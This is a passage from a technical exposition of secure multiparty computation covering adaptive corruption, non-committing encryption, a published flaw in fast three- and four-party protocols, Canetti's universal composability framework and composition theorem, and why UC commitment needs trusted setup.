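This deters a cheater only if it would lose enough by being caught. Suppose the honest parties' inputs are worth g to the cheater and it loses L if caught. With ε = 1/2, a cheater in the strong version gains g half the time and loses L half the time, so its expected gain is positive only if g > L. In the explicit-cheat version, the cheater gets the inputs whether or not it is caught, so its expected gain is positive whenever g > L/2.

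The protocol may also treat a party whose computer crashes as a cheater. Aumann and Lindell reply that an honest party can save its state to disk before each message and resume after a crash. They also give a variant that never treats stopping as cheating, but it needs an oblivious transfer secure against malicious parties.

### Choosing whom to corrupt during the run

In everything so far, the adversary chooses which parties to corrupt before the run begins. Cryptographers call this static or non-adaptive corruption. An adaptive adversary can corrupt parties during the run, using what it has already seen to choose them. When it corrupts a party, it obtains that party's memory, including its input, random bits and past messages.

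An adaptive adversary can be far more powerful than a static one. Suppose 1,000 parties publicly draw a random committee of ten to hold a secret, and the adversary can corrupt ten parties. A static adversary must choose before the draw, so it picks exactly that committee with probability below 10^(−23). An adaptive one can wait for the draw and then corrupt the whole committee. In *Practical and Employable Protocols for UC-Secure Circuit Evaluation over Zn*, Camenisch, Enderlein and Shoup argue that security in the real world means little without protection against adaptive corruption, because attackers break into computers all the time.

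Adaptive corruption makes simulation harder even when Alice only sends Bob an encrypted message. While both are honest, the simulator must show the adversary a ciphertext without access to the message, so it encrypts a string of zeros. This is enough against a static adversary, but an adaptive adversary can corrupt Bob after seeing the ciphertext. The simulator then receives the real message m and must produce a secret key that decrypts the old ciphertext to m. With ordinary encryption, the key decrypts it to zeros, so the adversary can detect the simulation.

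This doesn't happen with a one-time pad, where Alice and Bob share a random string k and Alice sends c = m ⊕ k. The simulator sends a random c and, after learning m, presents c ⊕ m as the key. But the pad must be as long as all the messages together, and Alice and Bob have to share it in advance.

Non-committing encryption gives the simulator the same freedom without a pad shared in advance. The simulator can create a fake ciphertext and later explain it as an encryption of any message, with random bits and keys that look genuine. Damgård and Nielsen (2000) explain in *Improved Non-Committing Encryption Schemes based on a General Complexity Assumption* that this makes it possible to build protocols against adaptive adversaries without assuming private channels. They constructed such encryption from public-key systems with an extra property, simulatability. Roughly, one can create a public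 key without knowing its secret key, or a ciphertext without knowing its content, and can also pretend to have done so. The simulator knows all the keys and contents, and can decide afterwards which ones to claim not to know.

Such schemes need interaction. Nielsen proved that encryption cannot be non-committing in the standard model of computation if Bob publishes one key and Alice sends a single ciphertext for each message. A fixed ciphertext decrypts to at most one message under each secret key. If secret keys are 256 bits long and messages are 1,000 bits long, the ciphertext can decrypt to at most 2^256 of the 2^1000 possible messages. For a random message, the simulator can therefore find a key that decrypts the ciphertext to that message with probability at most 2^(−744).

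The problem disappears in the random oracle model, where everyone can query a public function H that returns a random answer to each new query. Nielsen (2001), in *Non-Committing Encryption is Too Easy in the Random Oracle Model*, showed that any trapdoor permutation f is enough in this model. Alice picks a random r and sends f(r) together with H(r) ⊕ m. The simulator sends f(r) and a random string s. When it learns m, it sets H(r) to s ⊕ m. Nobody can detect this unless they have already inverted f to find r and queried H on it.

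A simulator can program a random oracle by choosing its answers afterwards, but it cannot do this with a real hash function, whose answers are fixed. In *Separating Random Oracle Proofs from Complexity Theoretic Proofs*, Nielsen proved that no function that replaces the oracle makes the encryption scheme non-committing. He attributed this gap between the random oracle model and the standard model to the simulator's ability to program the oracle.

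Proofs of adaptive security in the random oracle model are awkward to interpret, since no real system can have the property they establish. In *Let Attackers Program Ideal Models*, Jaeger treats this property as an intermediate step. He proves it in the ideal model, derives a weaker property that a real system could have, and takes the argument as heuristic evidence for the weaker property. His work also covers cases where no party is corrupted. In one scheme for searching encrypted data, each keyword has its own key, which the user reveals to search for that keyword. The simulator then has to explain earlier ciphertexts, as it would after a corruption.

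### Erasing what an attacker could find

Another solution is to assume that honest parties can permanently delete data. Alice and Bob first use ordinary encryption to agree on a random pad k. They then erase everything they used to do so, confirm the erasure to each other, and send the message m as c = m ⊕ k. If the adversary corrupts Bob afterwards, it finds only the pad. The simulator can present c ⊕ m as that pad because the key that would reveal the original one has been erased. The simulator can also handle a corruption before the erasure, because k has not yet been used to encrypt a message.

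The same idea works for proofs. In the ideal zero-knowledge functionality that Camenisch and colleagues use, the verifier learns the statement only in the prover's last message, so the prover can erase its secret before revealing the statement.

Camenisch and colleagues call secure erasure a pragmatic compromise and think a practical protocol is unlikely without it. In 2013 they estimated that their adaptively secure protocols would take 0.84 seconds on a laptop to compute one value of a pseudorandom function when one party holds the key and another holds the input. Their security guarantee depends on erasing every copy of the deleted data, including backups.

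### What malicious security costs now

In small groups with an honest majority, protection against malicious parties now requires very little communication. Brüggemann and Schneider (2026), in *When Trying to Catch Cheaters Breaks the MPC*, examine four fast protocols for three or four parties: Trident, Fantastic Four, SWIFT and Quad. Each is claimed to be secure against one malicious party chosen before the run, and none is claimed to be adaptively secure. Quad sends an average of five values per multiplication, counting both preparation and the run itself, and the others send six. These figures are of little use for judging two-party protocols, which have no honest majority.

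The protocols catch cheating through redundancy. Two parties can compute each message, so one sends it and the other confirms it, often with a hash. To save communication, the protocols combine the confirmations into one check at the end, which adds almost no communication per multiplication on average. Brüggemann and Schneider found that this shortcut makes Trident, Fantastic Four and Quad insecure. SWIFT's description is ambiguous and permits an insecure version.

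In Trident, three parties hold each intermediate value x as m_x = x + λ_x. All three know m_x, and each knows two of the three shares that add up to the mask λ_x. When they multiply x by y, each party receives a message that includes m_x times the share of λ_y that it lacks, hidden under a fresh mask. Suppose a cheater earlier caused one honest party to store m_x + d instead of m_x. The two honest parties then compute versions of the message meant for the cheater that differ by d times the cheater's missing share of λ_y, up to sign. The cheater receives one version in full and a hash of the other, so it can test guesses for the difference. If the values are single bits, there are only two candidates. The missing share reveals λ_y and therefore y. The final check detects the cheating only after the cheater has learned y.

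The published security proofs did not reveal this because they covered a version that checks every message immediately. In that version, the simulator can confirm a message by hashing what it has already shown the adversary. If the check is delayed, the correct hash can depend on an honest party's secret, which the simulator doesn't know.

Brüggemann and Schneider's repair runs the final check as a small secure computation that reveals only whether there was any inconsistency. For most of the protocols, the overhead does not grow with the size of the computation, but for the variant of Fantastic Four that guarantees a result even if someone cheats, it grows with the number of layers in the circuit. The flaw was also in working software, including MP-SPDZ, the most popular framework for such computations, whose maintainers addressed it before the attack became public.

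## The environment machine and the composition theorem

The sequential composition theorem covers protocols that run one after another. On an open network, many protocols run at once, and an attacker can carry information from one to another. In *On the Composition of Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems*, Goldreich and Krawczyk (1990) constructed two protocols that are each zero-knowledge, even under the strictest definitions known at the time, but are not zero-knowledge when run in parallel. They also proved that zero-knowledge under the original definition, which has no auxiliary input z, is not always preserved even when protocols run sequentially.

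### Secure alone, broken together

In his tutorial, Canetti describes a construction of this kind in terms of puzzles. The prover can solve any puzzle. The verifier cannot, and it cannot even tell a correct solution from a random string, including for puzzles that it made itself. Take any zero-knowledge proof that the prover holds a secret w, and add three messages at the end:

1. The prover sends a random puzzle p.
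2. The verifier sends a proposed solution s and a puzzle p′ of its own.
3. If s solves p, the prover reveals w. Otherwise, it sends a solution to p′.

This addition is harmless in a single run. The verifier cannot solve p, so it does not get w. The solution to p′ looks random to the verifier, so the simulator can send a random string in its place.

Suppose a cheating verifier runs two sessions with the same prover and receives the puzzles p₁ and p₂. In the first session, it answers p₁ with nonsense and submits p₂ as its own puzzle. The prover solves p₂. The verifier returns this solution in the second session, and the prover reveals w.

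Goldreich and Krawczyk's example needs a prover with unlimited computing power. They report that Uriel Feige and Adi Shamir found an example that has an efficient prover and needs only two copies of the same protocol, assuming that certain problems are hard.

For natural protocols, the result is less definite. Goldreich and Krawczyk showed that if a three-message proof has negligible soundness error and a simulator that runs the verifier without looking at its program, then an efficient randomized algorithm can already solve the underlying problem. The parallel version of the graph-isomorphism proof has three messages, so it has no such simulator unless graph isomorphism is that easy. This rules out the usual way of proving the parallel version secure, but it does not provide an attack.

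Nobody would add the puzzle messages to a real protocol, but a smaller mistake can have a similar effect. Suppose Alice and Bob run a key-exchange protocol to agree on a secret key k over an open network. Once they have the key, each replies "yes" to any message that equals k and "no" to any other. An attacker has almost no chance of guessing a long random key, so this rule is harmless on its own.

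But suppose Alice then uses k as a one-time pad to encrypt an order, either "buy" or "sell". The attacker intercepts the ciphertext c and sends Bob c ⊕ "buy". If the order was "buy", this string is k and Bob replies "yes". Otherwise, he replies "no". Canetti traces the example to an observation by Charles Rackoff in 1995 and notes that some prominent definitions of secure key exchange do not rule out this weakness.

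### An observer that takes part in the run

The security definition in *Universally Composable Security* (Canetti, 2001) examines a single session and adds an algorithm called the environment, which represents everything outside that session, including other protocols, their attackers and human users. A definition could instead include several sessions or a particular application, but Canetti objects that such definitions become more and more complex and still cover only the settings their designers had in mind.

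One can also state the stand-alone definition with an environment E, a distinguisher that also chooses the inputs. Before the run, E gives the parties and the adversary their inputs. After the run, it reads all the outputs and returns a bit, its guess about whether it is in the real or the ideal world.

In universal composability (UC), E can also exchange messages with the adversary at any point during the run. In a separate change, Canetti lets E give the parties new inputs during the run, so that the definition covers tasks with several stages, such as committing to a value and opening it later. These inputs can depend on earlier outputs.

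E cannot directly read the honest parties' memory or the messages between them, so it learns about those messages only through the adversary. It also learns which parties the adversary has corrupted. Otherwise, the simulator could corrupt everyone in the ideal world to simulate an attack that corrupted nobody in the real one.

The new definition catches the flaw in the key exchange. In the ideal world, a trusted party gives Alice and Bob a random key k and tells the simulator only that they have one. E reads k from Alice's output while the protocol is still running, then tosses a coin to decide whether the adversary should send Bob k or a different random string. In the real world, Bob always gives the right answer, but in the ideal world the simulator has to answer for him and is right only half the time, because either string looks random to it. E therefore has an advantage of 1/2. If E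 could act only before and after the run, it would learn k too late to carry out this test.

Let EXEC(π, A, E) be the bit that E outputs after a run of protocol π with adversary A. Then π *UC-emulates* a protocol φ if

for every efficient adversary A there is an efficient simulator S such that, for every efficient environment E,
| Pr[EXEC(π, A, E) = 1] − Pr[EXEC(φ, S, E) = 1] | is negligible.

The most important case is when φ is the ideal protocol for a functionality F, in which each party merely passes its inputs to F and outputs whatever F returns. If π UC-emulates this protocol, π *UC-realises* F.

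The order of the quantifiers lets S depend on A but requires the same S to work for every E. Canetti shows that the definition would be equivalent if S could also depend on E. A simulator for one universal environment works for every other environment, as with the universal adversary in the stand-alone definition.

Defining "efficient" precisely requires careful accounting of running time. Canetti considers only balanced environments, which give the adversary a running-time budget at least as large as the other parties' combined budgets. Without this rule, the simulator could have too little time to run the simulation, and some simple protocols would not emulate themselves.

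Details of this kind have changed repeatedly. Canetti released the paper in December 2000 and last revised it in February 2020. He says that the overall structure stayed the same while many important details changed. According to *The IITM model* (2020), which proposes a competing framework, researchers have found several problems in the UC model, some severe.

### Why the simulator cannot rewind

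Stand-alone simulators often rewind the adversary. Rewinding no longer helps, because the adversary can forward every message to E and wait for instructions. The simulator does not control E, so it cannot undo a message that E has already received.

In the graph-isomorphism proof, for example, E can play the cheating verifier. If the simulator guesses E's challenge wrongly, it cannot restart the round, because E has already seen the graph H. The simulator passes all k rounds with probability 2^(−k), while a real prover always passes, so E's advantage is 1 − 2^(−k).

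The definition thus restores the restriction to a single run of the adversary, which Canetti had removed in his 2000 definition. Canetti notes that this restriction rules out rewinding, the technique behind much of the older protocol analysis. Without rewinding, the simulator needs some other advantage over a real party, and for many tasks only trusted setup can provide it.

### An adversary that only relays messages

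Because E can communicate with the adversary throughout the run, E can direct the attack itself, and the adversary only has to relay messages. The dummy adversary delivers the messages that E specifies and forwards everything it receives to E. Canetti proves that a simulator for this one adversary is enough to show UC emulation.

Let S₀ be a simulator for the dummy adversary, and let A be any other adversary. The simulator for A runs both A and S₀ internally. It lets A communicate with E directly and passes A's instructions for the protocol to S₀. S₀ acts on them in the ideal world and returns the protocol's simulated messages to A.

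Suppose some environment E could distinguish this simulation from a real run with A. One could then combine E and A into a single environment E′ that uses the dummy adversary to send and receive A's messages. The view of the copy of E inside E′ is exactly that of a real run with A when E′ interacts with the real protocol and the dummy adversary, and exactly that of the simulation when E′ interacts with the ideal protocol and S₀. E′ would therefore distinguish these two cases, which contradicts the choice of S₀.

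This removes one quantifier, so it is enough to find a single S that works for every E. Canetti almost always uses this version in proofs but keeps the longer one as the main definition, because it is easier to see that the longer one captures security.

The construction also shows that S never has to inspect A's program. S runs longer than A by at most a fixed polynomial amount of time, which depends on the two protocols but not on A.

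### A one-time pad as a secure channel

A one-time pad is simple enough for a complete UC proof. The specification is a secure-message functionality, F_SMT, slightly simplified here from Canetti's version. It handles one message from Alice to Bob:

1. When Alice submits a message m, record it and tell the adversary that Alice has sent Bob a message of |m| bits.
2. When the adversary allows delivery, give m to Bob.

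If either party is corrupted, F_SMT also gives m to the adversary. If Alice is corrupted, the adversary can replace m until Bob receives it. In Canetti's general version, a leakage function determines what the adversary learns about m. Here, that function returns only the length of m.

The protocol itself relies on two ideal functionalities. The first is a dealer that picks a random key k of L bits and gives it to Alice and Bob on request. The second is an authenticated channel that carries one string of at most L bits from Alice to Bob. The channel shows the string to the adversary, which decides when to deliver it but cannot alter it while Alice is honest. The protocol has two steps:

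1. On input m, of length ℓ ≤ L, Alice gets k from the dealer and sends c = m ⊕ k_ℓ over the channel, where k_ℓ is the first ℓ bits of k.
2. On receiving c, Bob gets k from the dealer and outputs c ⊕ k_ℓ.

The adversary eavesdrops on the channel and chooses which parties to corrupt, but only before the run starts. By the previous argument, simulating the dummy adversary is enough, so the environment E gives all the instructions.

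When no party is corrupted, F_SMT sends the simulator S the message length ℓ. S picks a random ℓ-bit string c and reports it to E as the string on the channel. When E orders delivery, S lets F_SMT deliver the message.

E chooses m, sees c and, if it orders delivery, sees Bob's output. In the real world, for every message m and every string s of ℓ bits,

Pr[c = s] = Pr[k_ℓ = m ⊕ s] = 2^(−ℓ),

because k is uniformly random and independent of m. In the ideal world, Pr[c = s] is also 2^(−ℓ), since S picks c at random. Bob outputs c ⊕ k_ℓ = m ⊕ k_ℓ ⊕ k_ℓ = m in the real world, and F_SMT gives him m in the ideal world. The two views therefore have exactly the same distribution, however E chooses m and times the delivery.

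**Bob is corrupted.** S picks k itself and gives it to E when E asks the dealer for Bob's key. When Alice submits m, F_SMT gives m to S because Bob is corrupted. S computes c = m ⊕ k_ℓ, just as Alice would, and reports c to E.

**Alice is corrupted.** S again picks k and hands it over on request. E can now put any string c on the channel. When E orders delivery, S computes m′ = c ⊕ k_ℓ, submits m′ to F_SMT as Alice's message and allows delivery. Bob outputs m′, as he would in the real world.

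If both parties are corrupted, there are no honest outputs to match, and S itself runs the dealer and the channel. E's advantage is 0 in every case, even if E has unlimited computing power. Canetti calls this perfect emulation.

The same test exposes a reused pad. Suppose E chooses two ℓ-bit messages, m₁ and m₂, at random, and Alice encrypts both with the same k. E then checks whether c₁ ⊕ c₂ = m₁ ⊕ m₂, which always holds in the real world. In the ideal world, two separate copies of F_SMT reveal only the lengths, so S has to produce the ciphertexts without knowing m₁ ⊕ m₂ and passes the check with probability at most 2^(−ℓ).

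Canetti also gives a protocol that doesn't need a dealer. For each message, Bob creates a new public key and sends it over an authenticated channel to Alice, who encrypts the message with it. With ordinary secure encryption, the protocol realises a secure-message functionality against static corruption, although the two worlds are now only computationally indistinguishable. With non-committing encryption, it also withstands adaptive corruption.

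### The composition theorem

Let ρ be a protocol that uses copies of F, such as an auction in which the bidders send their messages through many copies of F_SMT. The copies may run at the same time. If π UC-realises F, one can replace every copy of F with a session of π. The result is the composed protocol, ρ^(F→π). The universal composition theorem states that

if π UC-realises F, then ρ^(F→π) UC-emulates ρ.

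It follows that if ρ UC-realises a functionality G using F, the composed protocol UC-realises G without F. The theorem also applies when π replaces an ordinary protocol that it UC-emulates, rather than an ideal functionality.

The composition is called universal because ρ can represent any way of running protocols together, whether in sequence, in parallel or with their messages interleaved. Like the sequential theorem, the universal composition theorem lets designers prove a large protocol secure piece by piece. Since ρ is arbitrary, the theorem also guarantees that π remains secure in systems its designers know nothing about, including systems that someone builds later to interfere with it. Canetti puts more weight on this second use.

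The theorem's most important condition is that the internal components of a session may not exchange inputs or outputs with anything outside it. Two one-time-pad sessions that get the same key from one dealer violate this condition, which is why the security of one session doesn't imply the security of both. Sessions in real systems often share components too, such as a long-term signing key, and Canetti points to extensions of the theorem for such cases.

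### Replacing one session at a time

Proving the theorem requires a simulator for the composed protocol, and again it is enough to simulate the dummy adversary. Since π UC-realises F, there is a simulator S_π for a single session of π. The simulator for the composed protocol runs one copy of S_π for each session, passes each session's messages to the corresponding copy, and relays all other messages unchanged.

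It remains to show that no environment E can detect the replacement. Let t be the maximum number of sessions, and define a series of intermediate worlds H₀, H₁, …, H_t. In H_i, the first i sessions run π and the remaining t − i use F with a copy of S_π. Thus H₀ is the original protocol ρ with the new simulator, and H_t is the composed protocol with the dummy adversary. If p_i is the probability that E outputs 1 in H_i, then

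p_t − p₀ = (p₁ − p₀) + (p₂ − p₁) + … + (p_t − p_(t−1)).

Suppose E distinguishes H₀ from H_t with advantage δ = |p_t − p₀|. One can use E to build an environment E\* that attacks a single session of π:

1. E\* picks a random i between 1 and t.
2. It runs E, the parties of ρ and every session except session i inside itself. Sessions before i run π, and sessions after i use F and S_π.
3. It connects session i to the outside session that it is trying to identify, passing messages and outputs in both directions.
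4. It outputs whatever E outputs.

If the outside session is π with the dummy adversary, E sees the world H_i. If it is F with S_π, E sees H_(i−1). E\* picks each i with probability 1/t, so its advantage is

| (1/t) · Σ (p_i − p_(i−1)) | = |p_t − p₀| / t = δ/t.

Since π UC-realises F, δ/t must be negligible. The number of sessions t is at most polynomial, so δ is negligible too, which proves the theorem.

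For the proof to work, the definition must let the environment take part throughout the execution, because E\* contains all the other sessions, and these can react to session i while it is still running. The definition must also require a single simulator that works for every environment. Otherwise the choice of S_π could depend on E\*, which already contains copies of S_π.

### How the errors add up

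The proof also gives a numerical bound. If no environment can distinguish a single session of π from F with an advantage above ε, then no environment can distinguish the composed protocol from ρ with an advantage above t · ε. For 2^20 sessions, about a million, with an error of 2^(−40) each, the bound is

2^20 · 2^(−40) = 2^(−20),

or about one in a million. To keep the total error at 2^(−40), each session would need an error of at most 2^(−60). With 2^40 sessions at 2^(−40) each, the bound reaches 1 and guarantees nothing. The one-time pad has error 0, so any number of sessions with separate dealers also has error 0.

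The bound ε has to hold against E\*, which carries out the computation of the entire system. An error of 2^(−40) established only for attackers with an hour of computing time may not apply to an E\* that also has to run the other million sessions.

Errors also add up when one proves security in stages. If π₁ UC-emulates π₂ with error ε₁, and π₂ UC-emulates π₃ with error ε₂, then π₁ UC-emulates π₃ with error at most ε₁ + ε₂.

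### When the rest does not fit into the environment

The step that builds E\* works only if E\* is one of the environments the definition covers. If the definition covers all efficient environments, it covers E\* as long as everything else in the system is efficient, because one efficient machine can then run all of it.

Canetti generalises the theorem to other classes of machines, provided that one machine in the class can reproduce any system made up of machines from the class. He calls such a class self-simulatable. All the protocols, adversaries, simulators and environments must belong to it. Without this condition, the theorem does not hold in general.

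Canetti credits Manoj Prabhakaran and Amit Sahai with a counterexample in which everything is efficient except F. It uses a kind of set from Goldreich and Krawczyk's counterexamples. For each n, there are 2^n numbered sets of n-bit strings. No efficient algorithm can distinguish a random member of any set from a random n-bit string. Given a random number i, no efficient algorithm can find a member of set i, except with negligible probability.

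F picks a random i and announces it. It then accepts a string x and a number j. If x belongs to set i, F outputs "success". Otherwise, it outputs a random member of set j. The protocol π also announces a random i, but it answers every input with a random string. An efficient environment cannot find an x in set i or tell a random member of set j from a random string, so π UC-realises F with respect to efficient environments.

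Now let ρ use two copies of F, which announce the numbers i₁ and i₂. ρ sends the first copy a random string and i₂. The first copy either outputs "success" or returns a member of set i₂. If it returns a member, ρ sends that string to the second copy, which then outputs "success". ρ therefore always succeeds with F, but it never succeeds if π replaces F.

As in the puzzle attack, one session provides the answer that the other needs. The proof of the theorem fails when session 1 is outside E\*, because E\* then has to run the second copy of F itself. To do so, it would have to test whether a string belongs to set i₂, which no efficient machine can do.

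## Why universal composability needs trusted setup

The composition theorem is useful only for functionalities that some protocol realises. Many protocols that are secure in the stand-alone sense do not meet the UC definition, including Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson's general protocol from 1987. The simplest task affected is commitment, the digital version of a sealed envelope. Canetti and Fischlin proved in *Universally Composable Commitments* that a committer and a receiver cannot UC-realise commitment on their own. They need trusted setup, which is something that all parties assume was in place and correct before the protocol started.

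### The sealed envelope as a functionality

The functionality F_COM handles one bit b that Alice commits to for Bob:

1. When Alice submits b, record it and tell Bob and the adversary that she has committed. Ignore any further bits from her.
2. When Alice asks to open the commitment, send b to Bob and the adversary.

A protocol that UC-realises F_COM would stop the bidder who copied Alice's commitment into a related scheme, because F_COM gives him nothing to copy. Proving such a protocol secure requires a simulator S that can handle the corruption of either party. If Alice is corrupted, S must extract her bit from her commitment messages, because it has to submit a bit to F_COM before she opens the commitment. If Bob is corrupted, S must send him a commitment without knowing Alice's bit b, then later open it to whichever bit F_COM reveals.

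A stand-alone simulator could extract the bit by letting Alice open her commitment and then rewinding her, but a UC simulator cannot rewind.

### A dishonest receiver can run the simulator

Suppose a protocol π between Alice and Bob UC-realises F_COM in the plain model, where they have authenticated channels but no other setup. Then there is a simulator S for the dummy adversary.

In the first case, Alice is corrupted. The environment E picks a random bit b, runs Alice's honest program on it and sends the resulting messages through the adversary. Once Bob reports that he has received a commitment, E opens it as the program prescribes. In the real world, Bob outputs b. In the ideal world, he outputs the bit that S submitted to F_COM, which S had to submit before Bob could report the commitment. This bit must therefore equal b, except with negligible probability μ. S worked it out from the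 commitment messages alone, while playing Bob's part.

Now let Alice be honest and Bob corrupted. Bob runs S locally, gives it Alice's messages as if they came from a corrupted Alice, and sends S's replies back to her. S is in the same situation as before, so it produces a bit to submit to F_COM. Bob reads this bit, which equals b with probability 1 − μ, before Alice opens her commitment.

Suppose an environment gives Alice a random bit and checks Bob's guess. In the real world, the guess is correct with probability 1 − μ. In the ideal world, a simulator is told only that Alice has committed, so its guess is correct with probability 1/2. The environment therefore distinguishes the two worlds with advantage 1/2 − μ, which contradicts the assumption that π is secure.

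The argument does not depend on any computational problem being hard. It fails in the stand-alone setting, because the simulator there can rewind Alice, while a dishonest Bob cannot rewind the real Alice. It also fails if Alice and Bob get help from several servers, most of them honest, and Canetti and Fischlin note that commitment is possible then. Alice can split her bit into shares that only a majority of the servers can combine. The simulator plays the honest servers, so it holds enough shares to recover the bit, but a dishonest Bob who controls only a minority of the servers does not.

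### How far the impossibility extends

Canetti and Fischlin's work and Canetti's original paper also ruled out coin tossing and zero-knowledge proofs in the plain model. Canetti, Kushilevitz and Lindell (2005) later studied functions of two private inputs in *On the Limitations of Universally Composable Two-Party Computation Without Set-Up Assumptions*. They proved that a dishonest party can do whatever the simulator can do to an honest party, including extract its input. A protocol can therefore be secure only if the dishonest party could learn as much in the ideal world. They call a function completely revealing for Alice if Bob can choose an input for which his output always determines Alice's input.

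The function a ∧ b is completely revealing for Alice, because Bob learns a by choosing b = 1. If only Bob receives the answer, the earlier protocol in which Alice sends him a is UC-secure. Now suppose Alice and Bob each hold a number, hers between 1 and 1,000, and Bob should learn only whether hers is larger. This function is not completely revealing, because a yes-or-no answer cannot distinguish all 1,000 possible values, so no protocol in the plain model UC-realises it.

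The condition is stricter when both parties receive the same output. A deterministic function can be computed securely in this case only if it depends on just one party's input and one can efficiently find an input that produces a given output. A two-person auction that announces the winner and the price to both bidders fails this condition because it depends on both bids. Two parties also cannot securely toss a coin together, even if the coin may land heads 99% of the time.

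Key exchange and secure messaging remain possible with authenticated channels alone. In those tasks, Alice and Bob protect a shared secret from an outsider, so there is no secret left to protect once either of them is corrupted.

Canetti and colleagues report that Lindell showed that any simulation-based definition that guarantees security alongside arbitrary other protocols implies a variant of UC security to which their impossibility results also apply. The environment therefore does not make the definition needlessly strict. The impossibility results hold even if the only other protocols running are copies of the same one.

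### A string with a trapdoor

In the common reference string model, all parties get a string that a trusted procedure draws from a specified distribution. The ideal world of F_COM has no such string, so the simulator S has to generate one, and can choose it together with a trapdoor, a secret that gives S extra abilities.

A commitment scheme by Camenisch and colleagues shows how this works. In a simplified version, let g generate a group of large prime order, of the kind used in Pedersen's scheme. The reference string consists of g and

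h = g^a, y = g^m · h^t, u = g^t,

where a and t are random and m = 1. The pair (y, u) is an encryption of g^m under the public key h, in a standard scheme called ElGamal, and a is the decryption key. The trusted procedure deletes a and t. To commit to a bit b, Alice picks a random x and publishes

C₁ = y^b · h^x, C₂ = u^b · g^x.

She opens the commitment by revealing b and x. If the adversary chooses whom to corrupt before the run, S can prepare the string accordingly.

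**If Alice is corrupted**, S generates the string with m = 1 and keeps a. It then computes C₁ · C₂^(−a), which is 1 if b = 0 and g if b = 1. If the result is anything else, Alice cannot open the commitment.

**If Bob is corrupted**, S generates the string with m = 0 and keeps t. Then C₁ = h^(tb+x) and C₂ = g^(tb+x), so the commitment depends only on tb + x. S commits to 0 using x, and can open the commitment to 1 by revealing x − t instead of x, because t + (x − t) = x.

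E can distinguish a string with m = 0 from one with m = 1 only if it can distinguish ElGamal encryptions of two different messages. The impossibility argument no longer works, because S needs the secret value a to extract Alice's bit. A dishonest Bob can still run S, but the trusted procedure generated his string without revealing a to him.

This scheme needs a new string for every commitment. If two commitments used the same string, a cheater could multiply Alice's C₁ by h^s and C₂ by g^s and present the result as his own commitment to the same bit. After she revealed x, he could open his with x + s. Canetti and Fischlin gave one protocol whose reference string grows with the number of commitments and another whose short string supports any number. In both protocols, Alice sends one message to commit and one to open.

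UC-secure commitment was the main tool missing for general protocols against malicious parties. Canetti and Fischlin used it to build the other main tool, UC-secure zero-knowledge proofs, without further cryptographic assumptions. In 2002, Canetti, Lindell, Rafail Ostrovsky and Sahai proved that with a common reference string, protocols for two or more parties can UC-realise essentially any functionality, including the two-person auction, however many parties are corrupted.

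The parties must trust whoever draws the string, since anyone who secretly kept *a* could read every commitment before its opening. Camenisch and colleagues call the string a "reasonable, pragmatic compromise", given that some setup is unavoidable. Canetti, Pass and shelat pointed out in *Cryptography from Sunspots* that the security proofs known at the time failed if the string's actual distribution differed even slightly from the specified one.

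### When everyone uses the same string

In the UC definition, a reference string belongs to one session, and only the parties to that session and the adversary receive it. Publishing one string for everybody would be far more convenient. Canetti, Dodis and colleagues (2007) showed in *Universally Composable Security with Global Setup* that a protocol that meets the UC definition can still allow harm that its ideal functionality would not when its string is shared this way.

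The main example is deniability. Suppose Alice proves a statement to Bob in zero knowledge, and Bob later wants to convince a journalist that she did. A recording of the graph-isomorphism proof wouldn't help him, because he could have simulated it. In a proof with a reference string, the simulator makes recordings that fit a string it chose itself. Bob can do that too, but he can't make one that fits the published string, because he lacks its trapdoor. A recording that fits the published string is therefore evidence that Alice proved the statement. A trusted party that only told Bob the statement was true would leave him no such evidence.

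Their generalised framework, GUC, treats the setup as a shared entity that exists in both worlds and E can consult directly. S can no longer invent the string, because E could detect that it differs from the published one. GUC security is equivalent to ordinary UC security for protocols without shared setup. But commitment is again impossible with a global reference string, because S must work without a trapdoor, so a dishonest Bob can run S on the published string. The same holds for any setup that provides only public information, even a random oracle that everyone can query.

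Canetti and colleagues therefore proposed two kinds of setup that also give parties private information. In a key registry, each party registers a public key once, and the registry ensures that the party can obtain the matching secret key. With an augmented reference string, an authority publishes a string and keeps a master secret, from which it can derive a personal key for any party that asks for its own. Honest parties never need their keys, but corrupted parties can request theirs, so S can obtain the keys of exactly those parties whose attack it must simulate. If a dishonest Bob runs S against an honest Alice, S needs Alice's key, which the authority won't give him.

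With either kind of setup, protocols can realise practically any functionality under standard assumptions, even against adaptive corruption. The authority for the augmented string could be something like a post office and need not always be available. If its master secret leaks, commitments already completed stay secure.

Shared setup can require more interaction. *GUC-Secure Commitments via Random Oracles* (2022) considers a global random oracle that lets the simulator observe some of the adversary's queries. It proves that a GUC-secure commitment using this oracle cannot consist of just one message to commit and one to open. Canetti and Fischlin's commitment needed only those two messages.

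### More computing power for the simulator

Prabhakaran and Sahai (2004), in *New Notions of Security*, avoided trusted setup by allowing more than polynomial computing power in the definition. They could not give this power to S alone, because the environment E\* runs copies of S in the proof of the composition theorem and so needs the same power. But if the real adversary also has this power, a dishonest Bob should again be able to run S.

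Prabhakaran and Sahai's answer is an oracle, which they call an imaginary angel, that solves certain hard problems only when those problems concern corrupted parties. The simulator S can use it against a corrupted Alice, but a dishonest Bob cannot use it against an honest Alice. The angel appears only in the security analysis, so the protocol runs without it.

Malkin, Moriarty and Yakovenko gave a concrete version in *Generalized Environmental Security From Number Theoretic Assumptions*. Each party's name is a large prime q of a special form, which defines a group with generators g₀ and g₁. The value g_b^x mod q can serve as a commitment to b. Opening it both ways requires x and y such that g₀^x = g₁^y, from which one can compute the exponent that turns g₀ into g₁. The angel can find such exponents, but only in the groups of corrupted parties. The security proof needs the new assumption that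 finding exponents in one group remains infeasible even with an oracle that finds them in every other group of the same size. Under assumptions of this kind, any functionality has a protocol without setup that remains secure against static adversaries under composition.

The guarantee is weaker in two respects. First, the ideal world now contains a stronger attacker. This is harmless in an auction, because if the auctioneer's announcement does not determine a losing bid, no amount of computing can reveal it. But it matters if the functionality relies on a hard problem. In the earlier example of g(x ⊕ y), a simulator that can invert g makes an insecure protocol count as secure.

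The other loss affects the rest of the system, because the composition theorem protects only protocols that are secure even when the adversary can consult the angel. Suppose a protocol ρ uses F and is secure against polynomial-time attackers because finding exponents in some group is infeasible. If an angel-based protocol replaces F, the theorem translates an attack on the combined protocol into an attack on ρ by an adversary that can consult the angel. If the angel finds exponents in that group, ρ may no longer be secure, and a malicious designer could build ρ to exploit this.

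Malkin and colleagues consider the reply that ordinary UC security has a similar limit. A protocol that is safe only against attackers with quadratic running time may also break when combined with a UC-secure one, because the UC simulator can run for longer. They still regret the loss, because security against polynomial-time attackers is such a natural requirement. Their regret is justified, since Canetti valued the composition theorem above all for protecting protocols in systems that the protocols' designers know nothing about.

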